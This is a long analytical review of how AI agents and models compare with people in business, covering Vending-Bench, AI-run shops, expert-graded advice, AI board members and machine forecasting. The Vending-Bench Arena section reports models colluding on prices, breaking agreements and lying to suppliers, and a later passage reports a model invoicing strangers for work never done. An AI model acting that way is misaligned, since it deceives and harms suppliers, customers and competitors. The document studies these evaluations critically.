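No human or model played this strategy. Epoch AI, a research group that collects test results, nevertheless concludes from the estimate that top models "capture only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". Gemini 4 Carbon reached only 26% of the estimated total, but that total is a calculation. A real player would have to find the right products without being told, and would lose some money to dishonest suppliers. The total also depends heavily on the assumed daily profit, since every $10 a day changes it by about $3,000. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged $44 a day over the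 whole year, and nobody knows whether a competent shopkeeper would make $60 or $200 a day in this simulation.

The human baseline in the first Vending-Bench was one person who played once, for five hours, with no prior knowledge of the task. This person finished with a net worth of $844.05, including unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini both did better on average over five runs, with $2,217.93 and $906.86, but each also had a run that ended below the initial $500.

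The players had different amounts of simulated time. The human reached day 67 and was still selling when the session ended. Judging by the sales figures that Backlund and Petersson report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs lasted roughly 124 days on average and o3-mini's roughly 107. Claude therefore gained about $14 a day, the human $5 and o3-mini $4, so the human would probably have finished ahead of o3-mini over the same number of days. One person's result can't show how well people in general would do, let alone experienced retailers.

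In one of the worst runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its goods as delivered before they had arrived and failed to stock the machine. It then declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI because its account was still being charged the $2 daily fee. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up. This agrees with evidence from longer simulations that forgetting is only part of the problem.

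Vending-Bench 2 has no human baseline, and its scores can't be compared with the $844 because the rules, the scoring and the length of play have changed.

### Price agreements, and how models broke them

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs published a test in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, all of which were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke eleven agreements and lied to suppliers.

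That article and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both give Claude Opus 5's winning result as $11,182. This is exactly its average from playing alone, so the figure probably comes from the solo test.

Undercutting an agreed price by one cent can be very profitable at first. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day from the cheapest machine, splitting evenly if prices are equal. At the agreed $2.15, each of the three agents sells 100 bottles and makes $65 a day. An agent that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 300 and makes $192, a gain of $127. If its rivals then start a price war that eliminates everyone's profit, it loses the $65 a day it would have made under the agreement. After two days of the price war, it has lost more than it gained. Repeatedly breaking agreements is profitable only if the other agents are slow to react or keep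 trusting the one that cheated them.

Price-fixing had appeared in earlier models too. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of water to $3, and had deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Among later models, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while Claude Opus 5.5 had considered collusion about thirty times and refused every time.

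Claude Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soft drink but told a competing wholesaler that its current supplier charged $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The wholesaler matched the $1.00 price.

### Money as the only measure

A score based only on money treats such a lie as skill, because it lowers the agent's costs just as finding a cheaper supplier would. It also rewards joining a cartel or refusing a refund. These actions can hurt a real company in ways that its bank balance after one year may not show. Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, suppliers talk to each other, and customers who can't get their money back go elsewhere. The published rules of Vending-Bench 2 mention no court or competition authority. An agent that keeps every promise therefore gives up income, and the score doesn't make up for the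 loss.

The instructions also tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and a person who read that before a game might bluff too. Some models also identified the setting as a simulation in which nobody would be hurt. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' notes on an earlier model, quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Yet the model refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Misconduct in the simulation is thus a warning that an agent might misbehave in a real shop, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

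It is unclear how much dishonesty raises the score. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and did much worse than Claude Opus 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). But GPT-6 Astra, which held the record until Gemini 4 Carbon beat it, never lied in these tests. Claude Opus 5.5 gave up collusion and earned less than Claude Opus 5, but those scores come from solo runs, in which there was nobody to collude with. A high balance evidently doesn't require cheating, so honest and dishonest players can end up with similar scores. A related weakness is that it is hard to tell from final results why agents succeed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, addresses this by also measuring how well an agent handles each site. A simple improvement to Vending-Bench would be to publish the number of lies and broken agreements beside each balance.

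### Vending machines in real offices

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run it under the name Claudius. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that the agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office chat system. Its instructions were to make a profit and not go bankrupt. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money in its first month, partly because Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, but did better later with newer models and better tools.

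By August 2025, seven such machines were in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the company's staff could help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

Real customers were harder to handle than simulated ones. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). The reporters were trying to break it, which ordinary shoppers rarely do, but any business that lets customers negotiate with an agent has to expect a few who will try.

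### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, manages the shop. It received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the goods, including the word game Bananagrams and books about AI. It also set prices, dealt with suppliers and hired the staff, who greet customers and stock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

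Luna made errors in routine work in its first weeks. It placed large unnecessary orders, including one for too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also failed to schedule anybody for a whole day, according to Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

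In August, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. Some agents in simulations failed similarly, writing rules for themselves and then not following them. Luna warned the worker repeatedly before recommending dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey also notes that such agents have difficulty acting unprompted, which is a serious weakness in a manager whose job includes noticing that an employee keeps coming in late.

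Fortune (2026) reported in June that Andon Labs also formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay. This protects the workers from Luna's mistakes, but it means Luna doesn't carry all the responsibilities of an ordinary shop owner.

There seem to be no published figures for the shop's revenue or losses. The latest evidence is from a visit by the news site SFGate in September 2026. Slashdot summarised it under a headline saying that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. One visit can't establish a shop's finances, though a loss would be no surprise. Andon Market's website lists opening hours of 56 hours a week. If one person is always on duty at a cost of $25 an hour, and half of each sale is left after paying for the goods, the shop needs sales of $2,800 a week, or $400 a day, to cover that wage, and more to cover rent.

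### What a single shop can show

Andon Market shows that an agent can recruit staff, stock a shop and keep it open for months with some human support. It has also exposed weaknesses that a simulation without employees could not, such as the forgotten attendance policy. It can't show whether Luna manages better or worse than a person, because there is no matched shop under a human manager. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) calls the project a "controlled experiment", but a controlled experiment would need such a shop.

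Publicity also complicates the comparison with a human manager. The shop's website advertises its coverage in the *New York Times* and on television, so some customers presumably come to see the AI and would not come for a human manager with the same stock. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The company also sells the platform on which such businesses run, so the shop may be worth keeping open at a loss if it brings in clients.

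A fair comparison would use pairs of similar shops with equal budgets, one under an agent and the other under an experienced manager. Suppose the monthly profits of two such shops typically differ by $5,000 for reasons unrelated to management (the standard deviation of the difference), and the better kind of manager adds $2,000. With the same 5% test and 80% power as in the example of the executive and the coin, the number of pairs needed is

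N ≥ [(1.645 + 0.842) × 5,000 ÷ 2,000]² ≈ 39

Thirty-nine pairs of boutiques would cost millions of dollars. Vending machines would be far cheaper, and Andon Labs already has the equipment and the office locations. The company could assign half the machines to human managers and half to AI, then swap them every few months.

### Many small businesses for a few days

Andon Labs has since tested more real businesses over a much shorter period. In the company's *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours.

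| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | –$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | –$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | –$256 |

The totals and averages are calculated from the results Andon Labs lists for each business. GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything, because it spent the least. An agent that left the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models, so over four days the ranking mostly reflects how little each one spent. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to find more than one buyer, which may be a better sign of how a business would do after the fourth day.

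A separate test had similar results and much worse conduct. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. Another model was inactive for over 40 hours straight. Andon Labs' rules banned unsolicited messages, which limited its agents' opportunities both to misbehave and to find customers.

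Neither test had human participants, and few people could build a profitable company from nothing in three days either. But a human baseline would be easy to add here. Fifteen people with some business experience could each get $1,000, the same tools and the same 77 hours, for a total of $15,000.

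## Experts grade AI advice and AI board meetings

An expert can mark a written recommendation in about an hour, while it may take years to see in a real business whether the advice was good. Two recent studies used expert marks to compare AI with people and reached opposite results. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) found that specialists preferred other specialists' answers to those of six language models. In an experiment by the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, assessors preferred a simulated board of AI agents to six boards of human executives. The people in the two studies worked under very different conditions, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

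### 413 problems from working life

Arnal and colleagues at Sovrano AI recruited 47 people with European management experience in finance, marketing, product development or general business. These specialists wrote 413 questions of about 200 words each, based on cases from their own work. Every question had to depend on European conditions, such as the role of works councils in German staffing decisions. Each specialist also wrote a checklist of five to ten things a good answer would do.

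Six models answered every question in one attempt, without tools or files. Two specialists then marked each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They scored it from one to five on knowledge of the field, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication, and practicality of the plan. They also marked each checklist item as met, partly met or missed, and ranked all the answers by preference. Each set of six answers took about five hours to mark, so the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours.

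An answer counts as solving a question if it averages at least 3 out of 5 across the five qualities and meets at least 60% of the checklist, with half credit for items it partly meets. For 33 of the questions, the specialists who wrote them also wrote ideal answers, which other specialists graded blind alongside the models' answers.

| Answers by | Solved, all 413 | Solved, same 33 | Quality (1–5), same 33 | Checklist met, same 33 |
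|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.62 | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 3.50 | 45.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 3.16 | 37.8% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 3.05 | 36.9% |

On the same 33 questions, the experts scored 92.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 39.4%, a gap of 53 points. The study's main results show a gap of 36 points because they compare the experts' score with Claude Fable 5's 56.9% on a different set of questions.

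Nearly all of that gap comes from the checklist. On the five qualities, Claude Fable 5 averaged 4.04 and the experts 4.33, both above the pass mark of 3. On the checklist, the model's average was just below the pass mark and the experts' was close to perfect.

### A German grocer considers Italy

In one question, the respondent runs a German grocery chain with €12 billion in revenue. Its EBITDA, or profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, is 6% of revenue. Its debt is 3.5 times EBITDA and may not exceed 4 times. The board wants a 7% margin and 20% more revenue within five years. The chain could open 300 stores in northern Italy, form a joint venture with an Italian supermarket company, or invest mainly in its German stores and test the Italian market with 40 leased shops. The answer must be a one-page memo that recommends one of these plans.

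Simple arithmetic counts heavily against the 300 stores:

EBITDA = 6% × €12,000 million = €720 million

room for new debt = (4 − 3.5) × €720 million = €360 million

cost of the stores and their distribution network = 300 × €4 million + €250 million = €1,450 million

The paper includes one model's memo, which got this right and recommended the German plan. One of its two graders gave it an average of 4.2 for quality, including full marks for communication, and the other gave it 1.8. Both marked it low for reasoning and found that it met at most two of the eight checklist items, so it failed with both.

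Some of the omissions are serious. The memo presented a plan for the board's approval without stating its total cost or its expected profit in year five. It estimated that growth in existing business would add €1.5 to €1.9 billion of the €2.4 billion in revenue the board wanted, but gave no figures for the rest. It also dismissed the joint venture rather quickly. The Italian partner's revenue of €2.1 billion would supply most of the growth the board wanted if the chain could count it as its own, and converting 100 of the partner's stores would cost only €100 million.

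Other checklist items are harder to defend. One requires the change in the group's total labour cost, although the question doesn't give the wage bill, and another requires a breakdown of investment over the five years. Anyone but the checklist's author would have to guess which figures to include. Meeting all eight items would take many invented figures and probably more than a page.

### An answer key as the human baseline

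That problem affects all 33 expert answers. The specialists who gave them had also written the questions and the checklists, so their score of 94.9% mainly shows that people can cover points they chose themselves. A proper human baseline would come from specialists who answered one another's questions without seeing the checklists. The specialists' seniority is also unclear. Arnal and colleagues chose them by CV and interview and based their pay on salaries for early-career professionals, but do not report their years of experience.

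The selection of questions lowered the models' scores as well. Before accepting a question, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answer it five times, and a Google model marked the answers against the checklist. If the average score exceeded 60%, the specialist had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. For example, the researchers rejected a question about which European country a software company should enter, because Claude Haiku 4.5 met 96% of the checklist. Getting a question accepted took about 30 attempts on average. Since 60% was also the pass mark in the test itself, the test consists of questions on which a language model had already done badly.

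With so many attempts, some questions may have got in by luck. Suppose each new wording makes a question no harder but has a 5% chance of scoring below the limit. The chance that at least one of 30 wordings gets through is then 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A specialist could also get below the limit by adding unusual items to the checklist, which lowers the score without making the business problem harder. The 56.9% therefore doesn't estimate what share of executive problems Claude Fable 5 can solve.

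These objections don't explain all of the experts' lead. When graders ranked the seven answers to a question, they put the expert's first 74% of the time and Claude Fable 5's first 9% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. The experts also scored higher on the five general qualities, but only by 0.29 points, and graders who had just ticked off a nearly complete checklist may have been generous with the other marks. Some of the lead may come from the experts' first-hand knowledge of the cases. Experienced managers do have that advantage, but a company could give a model much of the same information.

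### How far the graders agreed

Two specialists who marked the same answers often disagreed about which were better. Arnal and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between graders, it was 0.34 for the preference rankings, 0.35 for rankings by quality and 0.43 for rankings by checklist. Six answers make 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.34 means two graders typically agreed on the order of about ten pairs and disagreed on about five, if there were no ties.

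Marks this noisy are a poor measure of a single answer, as the grocery memo showed, but most of the noise averages out over hundreds of questions. Even in random samples of 100 questions, the gap between each model and the next was typically statistically significant. The ten harshest graders ranked the models in much the same order as the ten most lenient. Longer answers scored barely better, so the models didn't win marks simply by writing more.

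But averaging can't remove a bias that the graders share. Both graders of an answer used the same checklist, so if the checklist's author had an odd idea of what the answer should contain, both marks would reflect it. The ranking of the six models is more reliable than the gap between them and the experts, because none of the models had seen the checklists.

### An AI grader

The researchers also had DeepSeek v4-Pro, a Chinese language model, mark the six models' answers in the same way. It ranked the models in the same order as the specialists did, but its quality scores were further apart. It gave Claude Fable 5 an average of 4.54 for quality and Mistral Large 2.72, while the specialists gave them 4.14 and 3.04. On the checklist, it was stricter than the specialists with every model. GPT-5.5, for example, met 58.4% of the items according to the specialists and 51.1% according to DeepSeek.

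The AI grader's rankings agreed with an individual specialist's (tau of 0.47 to 0.51) more than two specialists' rankings agreed with each other. This is probably because the AI grader was more consistent. If two people each make many random errors, either will agree better with a steady third grader than with the other. Arnal and colleagues instead call the result an artefact of the AI grader's more widely spread scores, but tau depends only on the order of the answers, so spreading out the scores can't raise it except by breaking ties.

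An AI grader may therefore be good enough to rank models, but it would need calibrating against people before it could decide which answers pass. The published comparison also leaves out the experts' answers, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have placed them above the models', which is what matters for comparing AI with executives.

Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do not seem to have *EuroExec* scores. Arnal and colleagues expect adding models to get harder as the team loses touch with the specialists who marked the first set.

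### The same advice for every company

A grader who reads one answer at a time can't notice that a model gives every company the same advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina's "trendslop" study suggests that this happens, because the models mostly chose the long term over the short term. Rogelberg reports that over 15,000 trials the models also tended to favour technology that supports workers over technology that replaces them. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often didn't change these preferences. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies instead of choosing one.

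The researchers' explanation is that the models' training text presents some business terms favourably, and the models repeat what is popular. That is plausible, but Rogelberg mentions no human baseline, and managers and consultants follow fashions too. A forced choice between two broad strategies may also contain too few facts to justify different answers.

A better test would change one fact in a detailed case. If the grocery chain's debt were equal to its EBITDA instead of 3.5 times as high, it could borrow another €2,160 million, enough for the 300 Italian stores. A model could still be right to recommend the German plan, because margins in Italy are lower, but it should no longer cite the debt limit. Graders would need to compare the two memos to see whether the advice reflected the changed fact. Even then, they might simply favor the same fashionable strategies as the models, a doubt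 that also applies when models and investors agree about start-ups.

### Six human boards and one AI board

Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of Wharton compared whole board meetings rather than written answers. Stern (2026) describes their experiment in *Aye, robot*, an article for the magazine of Britain's Institute of Directors. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents discussed the same business case with the same agenda. The researchers kept transcripts of the two-hour meetings. According to INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the AI agents spoke to one another without human help, followed normal board procedure and used a structured memory.

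Human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria: the quality of the decision, how easily a company could implement it, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of discussion, and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost everything. Assessors wrote that the human boards "hesitated and circled around options without landing on a clear strategy" and showed "limited engagement with the pre-read". The AI board cited figures from the documents, resolved discrepancies between them, and attached next steps to its decisions. It was weaker on the informal and personal parts of board work, such as building trust.

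Most of these criteria measure how well a board runs its meeting. Software agents start with an advantage on participation, fairness and use of facts because their designers set them up to read every page and let each other speak. Even the praise for decision quality is about clarity, but a clear decision can still ruin the company, and a board that hesitates may have noticed that it lacks the information to decide. The case had no real outcome, so the experiment can't show which board made the best decision.

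The sample is also very small. If all seven boards were equally good, the AI board would still have a one in seven chance of coming first. Winning on many criteria is weaker evidence than it seems, because an assessor who likes a meeting will tend to score it higher on all of them. Neither Stern nor the summary gives numerical scores or states whether the assessors knew which transcript came from the AI board, though they would probably have guessed.

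The researchers could easily fix part of this by running the AI board fifty times on several cases. They could also ask a single model for a two-page recommendation. If assessors liked it as much as the board's work, the simulated discussion would have added nothing.

The human directors had a much harder task than the experts in *EuroExec*, who wrote alone about cases they knew and had composed the marking scheme themselves. The directors had to agree with one another, within two hours, about a case that some of them had apparently barely read. Real directors often don't read their papers thoroughly either, so the board experiment may be closer to ordinary practice. Shekshnia and Yakubovich don't recommend replacing directors with AI. Shekshnia suggests using it to summarise board papers, work out alternative scenarios and point out when a discussion has drifted.

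### Software with a seat on the board

Some companies have announced AI directors. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, gave a board seat to VITAL, a program that assessed biotechnology companies. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would vote on investments like the other members. Klee's *This algorithm now sits on a venture capital firm’s board of directors* cited a BBC report that VITAL had approved two investments, and said most experts considered the appointment something of a publicity stunt. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, told *The Nikkei* in 2017 that VITAL was an observer and had no vote.

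VITAL applied a set of rules to about 50 measures of risk. It was not a language model, and is more like a rule-based baseline than a modern AI agent. With its support, the firm invested in Insilico Medicine and Pathway Pharmaceuticals. In AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*, Finkel, then Australia's chief scientist, called the experiment "so successful" that a second version was on its way. But there seems to be no public list of the companies VITAL rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether its choices were good.

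Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, made a similar appointment in September 2025. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) introduces SKAI, a system based on a Kazakh language model, as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI can draw on the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's sustainability report, *Board of Directors*, lists SKAI as one of eight members but doesn't count it among the four independent directors.

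Whether SKAI can legally vote is uncertain. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors and forbids them to delegate their work. The fund, replying to a shareholders' association, said that its own special law lets the government, its sole shareholder, elect the board. Ospanov objects that this settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. He also asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes without meeting, as it did in 16 of 21 cases in 2025.

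According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election. The fund has apparently not published SKAI's votes or the reasons for them, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever disagreed with the human directors or whether it was right. The board decides by simple majority, so SKAI's one vote out of eight matters only when the other members are almost evenly split.

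*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes SKAI's first meeting and is the most detailed public account of SKAI at work. SKAI reported that the fund had bought 721 billion tenge of goods from domestic producers in the first nine months of 2025, 75% more than in the same period of 2024, and predicted that the total for the year would be well above plan. Anyone with the year-end figures could check that forecast, but it was an easy one to make because three quarters of the year had already passed and SKAI had information about a large order for locomotives.

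## Earlier machine forecasts of bankruptcy, earnings and start-up success

SKAI's forecast for the Kazakh fund covered only the last three months of a year. Longer-range forecasts are harder. Since 1968, long before language models existed, researchers have used formulas and learning programs to predict which companies will go bankrupt, how much they will earn and which start-ups will succeed. The programs have often matched or beaten professionals, but several of the best results shrank or disappeared when other researchers checked whether the program had indirect access to the answers.

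### Altman's bankruptcy formula

Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, published a formula known as the Z-score in 1968. Altman (2000), in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, explains how he built it and how it did over the next three decades. He paired 33 American manufacturers that filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965 with 33 survivors of similar size in the same industries. He then tried 22 financial ratios and kept the five that together separated the two groups best:

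Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅

Four of the ratios are amounts divided by the company's total assets: working capital (X₁), the profits it has kept over its whole life (X₂), this year's profit before interest and tax (X₃), and sales (X₅). X₄ is the market value of the company's shares divided by its total liabilities.

In the original sample, a cut-off of 2.675 produced the fewest errors. Every company below 1.81 failed and every company above 2.99 survived. Altman called the range between those two values the "zone of ignorance".

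Suppose a company has assets of $100 million, working capital of $10 million, retained profits of $20 million, a profit of $8 million this year and sales of $120 million. Its shares are worth $60 million and it owes $60 million. Its score is

Z = 0.12 + 0.28 + 0.26 + 0.60 + 1.20 = 2.46

The 2.675 cut-off would predict bankruptcy for this company, but the 1.81 cut-off would not. If its share price doubled with no change in its accounts, the score would rise to 3.06 and neither cut-off would predict bankruptcy.

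Using the last accounts before bankruptcy, the formula correctly classified 31 of the 33 failures and 32 of the 33 survivors. Those accounts were on average seven and a half months old when the company filed. With accounts from one year earlier, it correctly classified 23 of 32 failures (72%) and 31 of 33 survivors.

Altman had chosen the weights to fit these same companies, so later companies provide a fairer test. The table shows the share of failing companies that the formula correctly identified.

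| Failing companies | Last accounts, cut-off 2.675 | Last accounts, cut-off 1.81 | Accounts a year earlier, cut-off 2.675 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 33 | 94% | 88% | 72% |
| Another 25 of similar size | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| 86 from 1969–75 | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| 110 from 1976–95 | 85% | 78% | 75% |
| 120 from 1997–99 | 94% | 84% | 74% |

Thirty years later, the formula still caught most failures with the same five fixed weights, but it raised many more false alarms. In the original sample, it wrongly flagged one of the 33 healthy companies. By 1999, more than 20% of American industrial companies scored below 1.81, and most of them were not about to go bankrupt. The share-price term had also become unreliable. The average score had risen from between 4 and 5 to almost 10, mainly because of the stock market boom.

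Marcus Odom and Ramesh Sharda brought neural networks to bankruptcy prediction in 1990. These programs learn their own weights and can let the effect of one ratio depend on another. Odom and Sharda trained one on Altman's five ratios for 129 companies, and it recognised more of the failures in a held-back group than Altman's statistical method did. In a larger comparison in 1994, Altman, Giancarlo Marco and Franco Varetto tested both methods on more than 1,000 Italian companies and found them about equally accurate. They also warned that the networks sometimes gave ratios illogical weights and fitted the training companies too closely.

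Updating the weights in the old formula may help as much as replacing it. *Bankruptcy Prediction and Corporate Governance* (2020), a master's thesis, found that the 1968 version still worked after the financial crisis, but new weights worked better. The sample was only 30 bankrupt and 30 healthy companies, so this is weak evidence.

### Why most bankruptcy warnings are false

Half of the companies in Altman's original sample went bankrupt, but in an ordinary year only a small share of companies do. A bankruptcy warning is therefore much less likely to be correct in ordinary use than it was in the sample.

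Suppose 1% of companies fail each year, and a model is right about 90% of the failing companies and 90% of the healthy ones. Among 10,000 companies, 100 fail and the model warns about 90 of them. It also warns about 990 of the 9,900 healthy companies. The share of its warnings that are correct is

90 ÷ (90 + 990) ≈ 8%

About eleven out of twelve warnings are false. A rule that never warns would be correct for 99% of companies, compared with 90% for the model, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events.

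The 1999 figures suggest the Z-score did worse than this example. If 100 of 10,000 companies failed and the formula caught 84% of them, but more than 2,000 companies scored below 1.81, then only about 4% of its warnings were correct.

The warnings can still be useful. In the example, a warning raises the estimated chance of failure from 1% to 8%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1%. There are eleven false alarms for every correct warning, so acting on every warning pays if each failure caught saves more than eleven times the cost of a false alarm. The model would therefore benefit a bank that only has to look at a loan file again after each warning, but not a board that closes a division each time.

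Some warnings may also turn out to be false because managers acted on them. *Financial Distress Prediction in an International Context*, a review of the Z-score, notes that Altman suggested in 1983 that managers could use it to guide a turnaround. If they succeed, the company survives and the formula appears to have been wrong. This problem can affect any forecast of what will happen to a company if its managers can read it.

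### Machines and analysts on company earnings

Stock analysts publish forecasts of company earnings, so researchers have an unusually large human baseline. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, compared the analysts with a random forest, a program that averages the answers of many decision trees. They used American data from 1986 to 2019, with more than a million monthly forecasts at each of five horizons. The figures below are for earnings per share. Squaring the errors makes large misses count for more.

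| Horizon | Analysts' average overestimate | Analysts' average squared error | Random forest's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $0.028 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Two quarters | $0.053 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| Three quarters | $0.072 | 0.132 | 0.121 |
| One year | $0.154 | 0.686 | 0.670 |
| Two years | $0.384 | 2.009 | 1.897 |

The random forest was more accurate than the analysts at every horizon, but by only 2% to 8%. The analysts' forecasts were also its most important input. The study therefore shows that a program could improve on those forecasts, but does not show that it could replace them.

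Most of the improvement at the longer horizons could be achieved without machine learning. The analysts overestimated two-year earnings by $0.384 on average. Subtracting that amount from every forecast would reduce their average squared error by 0.384², or about 0.147, to 1.862, which is better than the random forest's 1.897. Subtracting the average one-year overestimate from the one-year forecasts gives an error of 0.662, again slightly better than the random forest. This comparison favors the corrected forecasts, because nobody could have known the exact corrections in advance, but it suggests that much of the random forest's advantage came from its forecasts being less optimistic.

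Van Binsbergen and colleagues also reported that investors could profit from the gap between the two sets of forecasts. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, put the reported profit at 1.54% a month above what the usual measures of risk would explain, or about 20% a year. They traced it to look-ahead bias, meaning that the model had used information not yet available at the time of the forecast. Removing the bias eliminated the profit. After the correction, simple linear models forecast as accurately as the machine-learning model, although the original study had found such linear models worse than the analysts.

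Look-ahead bias, an older form of contamination, can be subtle. *Real Time ML* (2024) gives the example of companies whose assets grow fast, which tend to have poor share returns. Researchers published this pattern in the mid-2000s, so a test that lets a program use it to trade in the 1990s gives the program information that no investor had then. Sterling Yan, a finance researcher, found that trading with machine learning still made money without such information, but he says in Lehigh University's *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?* that it is "not as impressive as shown by previous studies".

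*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) tested an "AI analyst" that predicted share returns from company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. The AI beat most human analysts, and did best when there was a great deal of public information. People did better on companies in financial distress and on those with many intangible assets, such as patents or brands, where it helps to know how a particular company or industry works. Combining the AI with human analysts avoided many of the most extreme errors. After new kinds of data became available, analysts whose employers had invested in AI caught up, so the human baseline in such comparisons also changes over time.

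### GPT-4 and accounts without names

In 2024 Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev tested the language model GPT-4 Turbo on a similar task in *Financial statement analysis with large language models*. They gave it the balance sheets and income statements of thousands of American companies, with the names removed and the years replaced by neutral labels, and asked it to predict whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. When instructed to work through trends and ratios step by step, it was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for analysts. A neural network trained only for this task did about as well.

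The analysts had forecast amounts, which the researchers converted into rises and falls. Analysts tend to be too optimistic, so they probably predicted too many rises, which could explain part of the seven-point gap. The study covered enough companies to distinguish a 60% success rate from chance, but any single forecast still had a 40% chance of being wrong.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev checked for contamination by asking the model to name the company and the year from the figures, which it could rarely do. They also found that the model was similarly accurate on results that came out after its training. The second check is much stronger, because a model may associate a pattern of figures with what happened next without being able to name the company.

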